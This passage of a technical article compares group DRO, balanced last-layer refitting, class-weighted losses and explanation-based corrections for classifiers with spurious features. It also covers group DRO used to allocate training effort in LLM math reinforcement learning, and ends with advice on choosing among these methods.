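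The table compares the label requirements on Waterbirds. (For automatic feature reweighting and HSFM, it assumes that the whole validation set is used for tuning.)

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning only | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 4,795 | 1,199 | The whole network, once for each setting tried |
| Balanced refit | 1,199 | 0 | The whole network once, then the last layer |
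| Automatic feature reweighting | 0 | 1,199 | The whole network once, then the last layer |
| HSFM | 0 | 1,199 | The whole network once, then the last layer |

### Weighting the loss of the last layer

A robust loss can also train the last layer alone, as when Rosenfeld and colleagues ran group DRO on frozen features. A weighted loss uses every example, including those a balanced subset would leave out. The weights should also have a lasting effect, because the theorems in which they stop mattering concern models that fit all their training data. A last layer often can't do that, since it has fewer useful features than the held-out examples it is trained on.

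The usual choice of weights gives each class or group the same total weight. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, asked whether this is best when one class is rarer than the other. In their model, the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the last layer minimizes a weighted squared loss. Let π₊ be the share of the rare class, π₋ the share of the common class, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. Equal total weight means weighting each rare example by π₋/π₊. When both numbers are large, the weight that minimizes the error of the worse class is

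ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ).

The proof assumes that giving a class more weight always lowers its own error and raises the other's, which held in their simulations.

With plenty of data, δ and the second term are close to zero, and equal total weight is best. With less data, the rare class should get more than half of the total weight. Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per feature, so δ = 0.2. Equal total weight gives each rare example a weight of 4, while the formula gives 4 + 3 · 0.2/0.2 = 7. Once δ reaches 2π₊, which is 0.4 here, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal, and more weight on the rare class is always better.

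We can calculate how much this helps from the paper's equations. The next table gives the results for δ = 0.2, with the class averages four standard deviations apart.

| Treatment of the rare class | Error on the worse class |
|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% |
| Equal total weight (4) | 5.7% |
| Best weight (7) | 5.5% |
| Discarding common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% |

In this case the exact weight matters little, but discarding data loses nearly all of the benefit. The gain from the best weight can be larger with very few examples. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network to recognize straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of people have it. With only 20 retraining images, the formula's weight gave a much lower error on the worse class than equal weighting did. The formula requires an estimate of how many features are really in use, so they counted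 the directions that account for 99% of the variance in the features and found three.

The analysis covers classes, and its model contains no spurious feature that could define groups. For groups, the best weights may even favor the majority, since Hill and colleagues found that the best mix for MultiNLI has more majority than minority examples. Equal weighting is a sensible starting point, but the weights are worth tuning.

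### When minority examples are scarce

The study by Delzer and Bender gives an idea of how these methods do under much harder conditions. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares** are artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- **CelebA Smiling** has a watermark whose opacity goes with the label.
- **CelebA Blond** is the familiar hair-color task.
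- **Camelyon17** has tissue images from two hospitals with different color casts.
- **Follicles** has microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size goes with their stage of development.

They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, for nine tests in total. Each of the eight constructed versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, including only 8 and 2, respectively, from the smallest group. For every test, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM and then applied each correction to that same network.

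Besides group DRO and the refit, the tests also covered three methods that build on techniques for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC estimates the direction of the spurious feature in the network's internal representation and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's prediction changes and shows the results to a teacher. If the teacher judges that the true label hasn't changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

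The next table averages the paper's results over the nine tests. All the methods that use group labels had the correct ones.

| Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy over the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Balanced refit | 35.8% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 63.4% | 84.1% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than the refit in seven of the nine tests, but higher mean accuracy in only five. The setup put the refit at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took the refit's balanced examples from the training set, which provided only 32 images in the eight small tests. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss left to train on. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network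 still misclassified some, the refit beat group DRO, 70.8% to 66.7%.

Group DRO can change the features, but that need not be why it won the other tests. CFKD did best overall, even though it retrained only the last layer in this study. On the version of Squares with two minority groups, CFKD reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 50.3% for group DRO and 4.8% for the refit. The ERM features must therefore have contained good information about the small square, even without pretraining, but the refit lacked suitable data.

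CFKD obtained that data using a teacher network trained on balanced data, which nobody would have in practice. A human expert replacing the teacher would have to judge four edited images for every original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000.

The individual results are also very noisy, partly because two validation images per minority group are too few to choose between models. On one version of CelebA Smiling, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with error-prone labels from an automatic method. That method groups images by which parts the network relied on and produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests.

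Group DRO took several hundred passes through the data to converge, sometimes more than a thousand, while the refit usually needed only a few. But no group DRO run took more than two hours, so the extra computing time hardly matters on datasets this small.

### Weights that direct training effort

Group DRO also has uses where there is no misleading cue. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models learning to solve math problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the solutions that scored above the average for that problem more likely. If every solution is right, none is above average and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Ordinary training still gives every problem the same weight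 and number of attempts, so much of the computation goes to problems the model can already solve.

The groups here are levels of difficulty. The training program sorts problems by how often the model has recently solved each one in at least one of eight attempts, and problems move between groups as the model improves. Two methods were tested separately. The first gives each group a weight proportional to exp(η · S), where S is a running average of the group's loss. The second keeps the weights equal but gives some groups more attempts than others, with an average of four per problem. The paper's analysis suggests making the number of attempts proportional to the square root of the variance in the training signal, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many attempts.

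Three sizes of the Qwen3 model were trained on about 14,100 problems. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Weighted problems | Redistributed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

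Both methods gained 5 to 7.5 points without increasing the average number of attempts. The running average in the weights seems to help. In a smaller experiment, a simpler form of group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 37.7% but put nearly all the weight on about 12 groups. The version with the running average spread the weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%.

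In this use of group DRO, a language model has to produce a whole solution, and the groups change during training. The refit comparisons used classifiers with a fixed spurious feature, fixed groups and a short list of possible labels, so the results on Waterbirds and CelebA give no reason to think that Panaganti and colleagues could have got the same gains by retraining the last layer.

### Choosing a method

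When a classifier has a known spurious feature and a few hundred balanced held-out examples are available, the refit is the obvious thing to try first. It takes minutes and gives a rough idea of whether the core feature is decodable. If accuracy stays low, repeating the refit with half of the examples can help show why. A large drop in accuracy suggests that more held-out data would help, while little change suggests that the features are the problem.

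If the core feature isn't decodable, retraining only the last layer can't help much. Group DRO might help by changing the features, if the training data contains enough minority examples, but nobody has tested this case properly. There is better evidence for pretraining, which greatly improved BERT's features on MultiNLI.

Group DRO is more worth using when the training data has group labels but there is no held-out data, since refitting the last layer on examples the network has already learned often works badly. Saving the minority examples for the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, is a reasonable alternative for images but less so for text. When only a small validation set has group labels, automatic feature reweighting and HSFM are more practical.

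Balanced subsets are less suitable when there are many groups, because balancing cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Two labels and four yes-or-no cues already make 32 groups, some of which may have only a handful of examples. A weighted loss on the last layer uses all the data. Group DRO on the whole network does too, but its estimates of the group losses become noisy. Even with evenly sampled groups, a batch of 128 examples would contain only four from each.

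The computing budget matters mainly for large networks. If the budget covers only one full training run, ERM followed by a refit is the safer choice, because group DRO depends heavily on its settings. If it covers a proper search over those settings, group DRO is most worth trying on tasks like MultiNLI, where a well-tuned run still outperformed refitted ERM.
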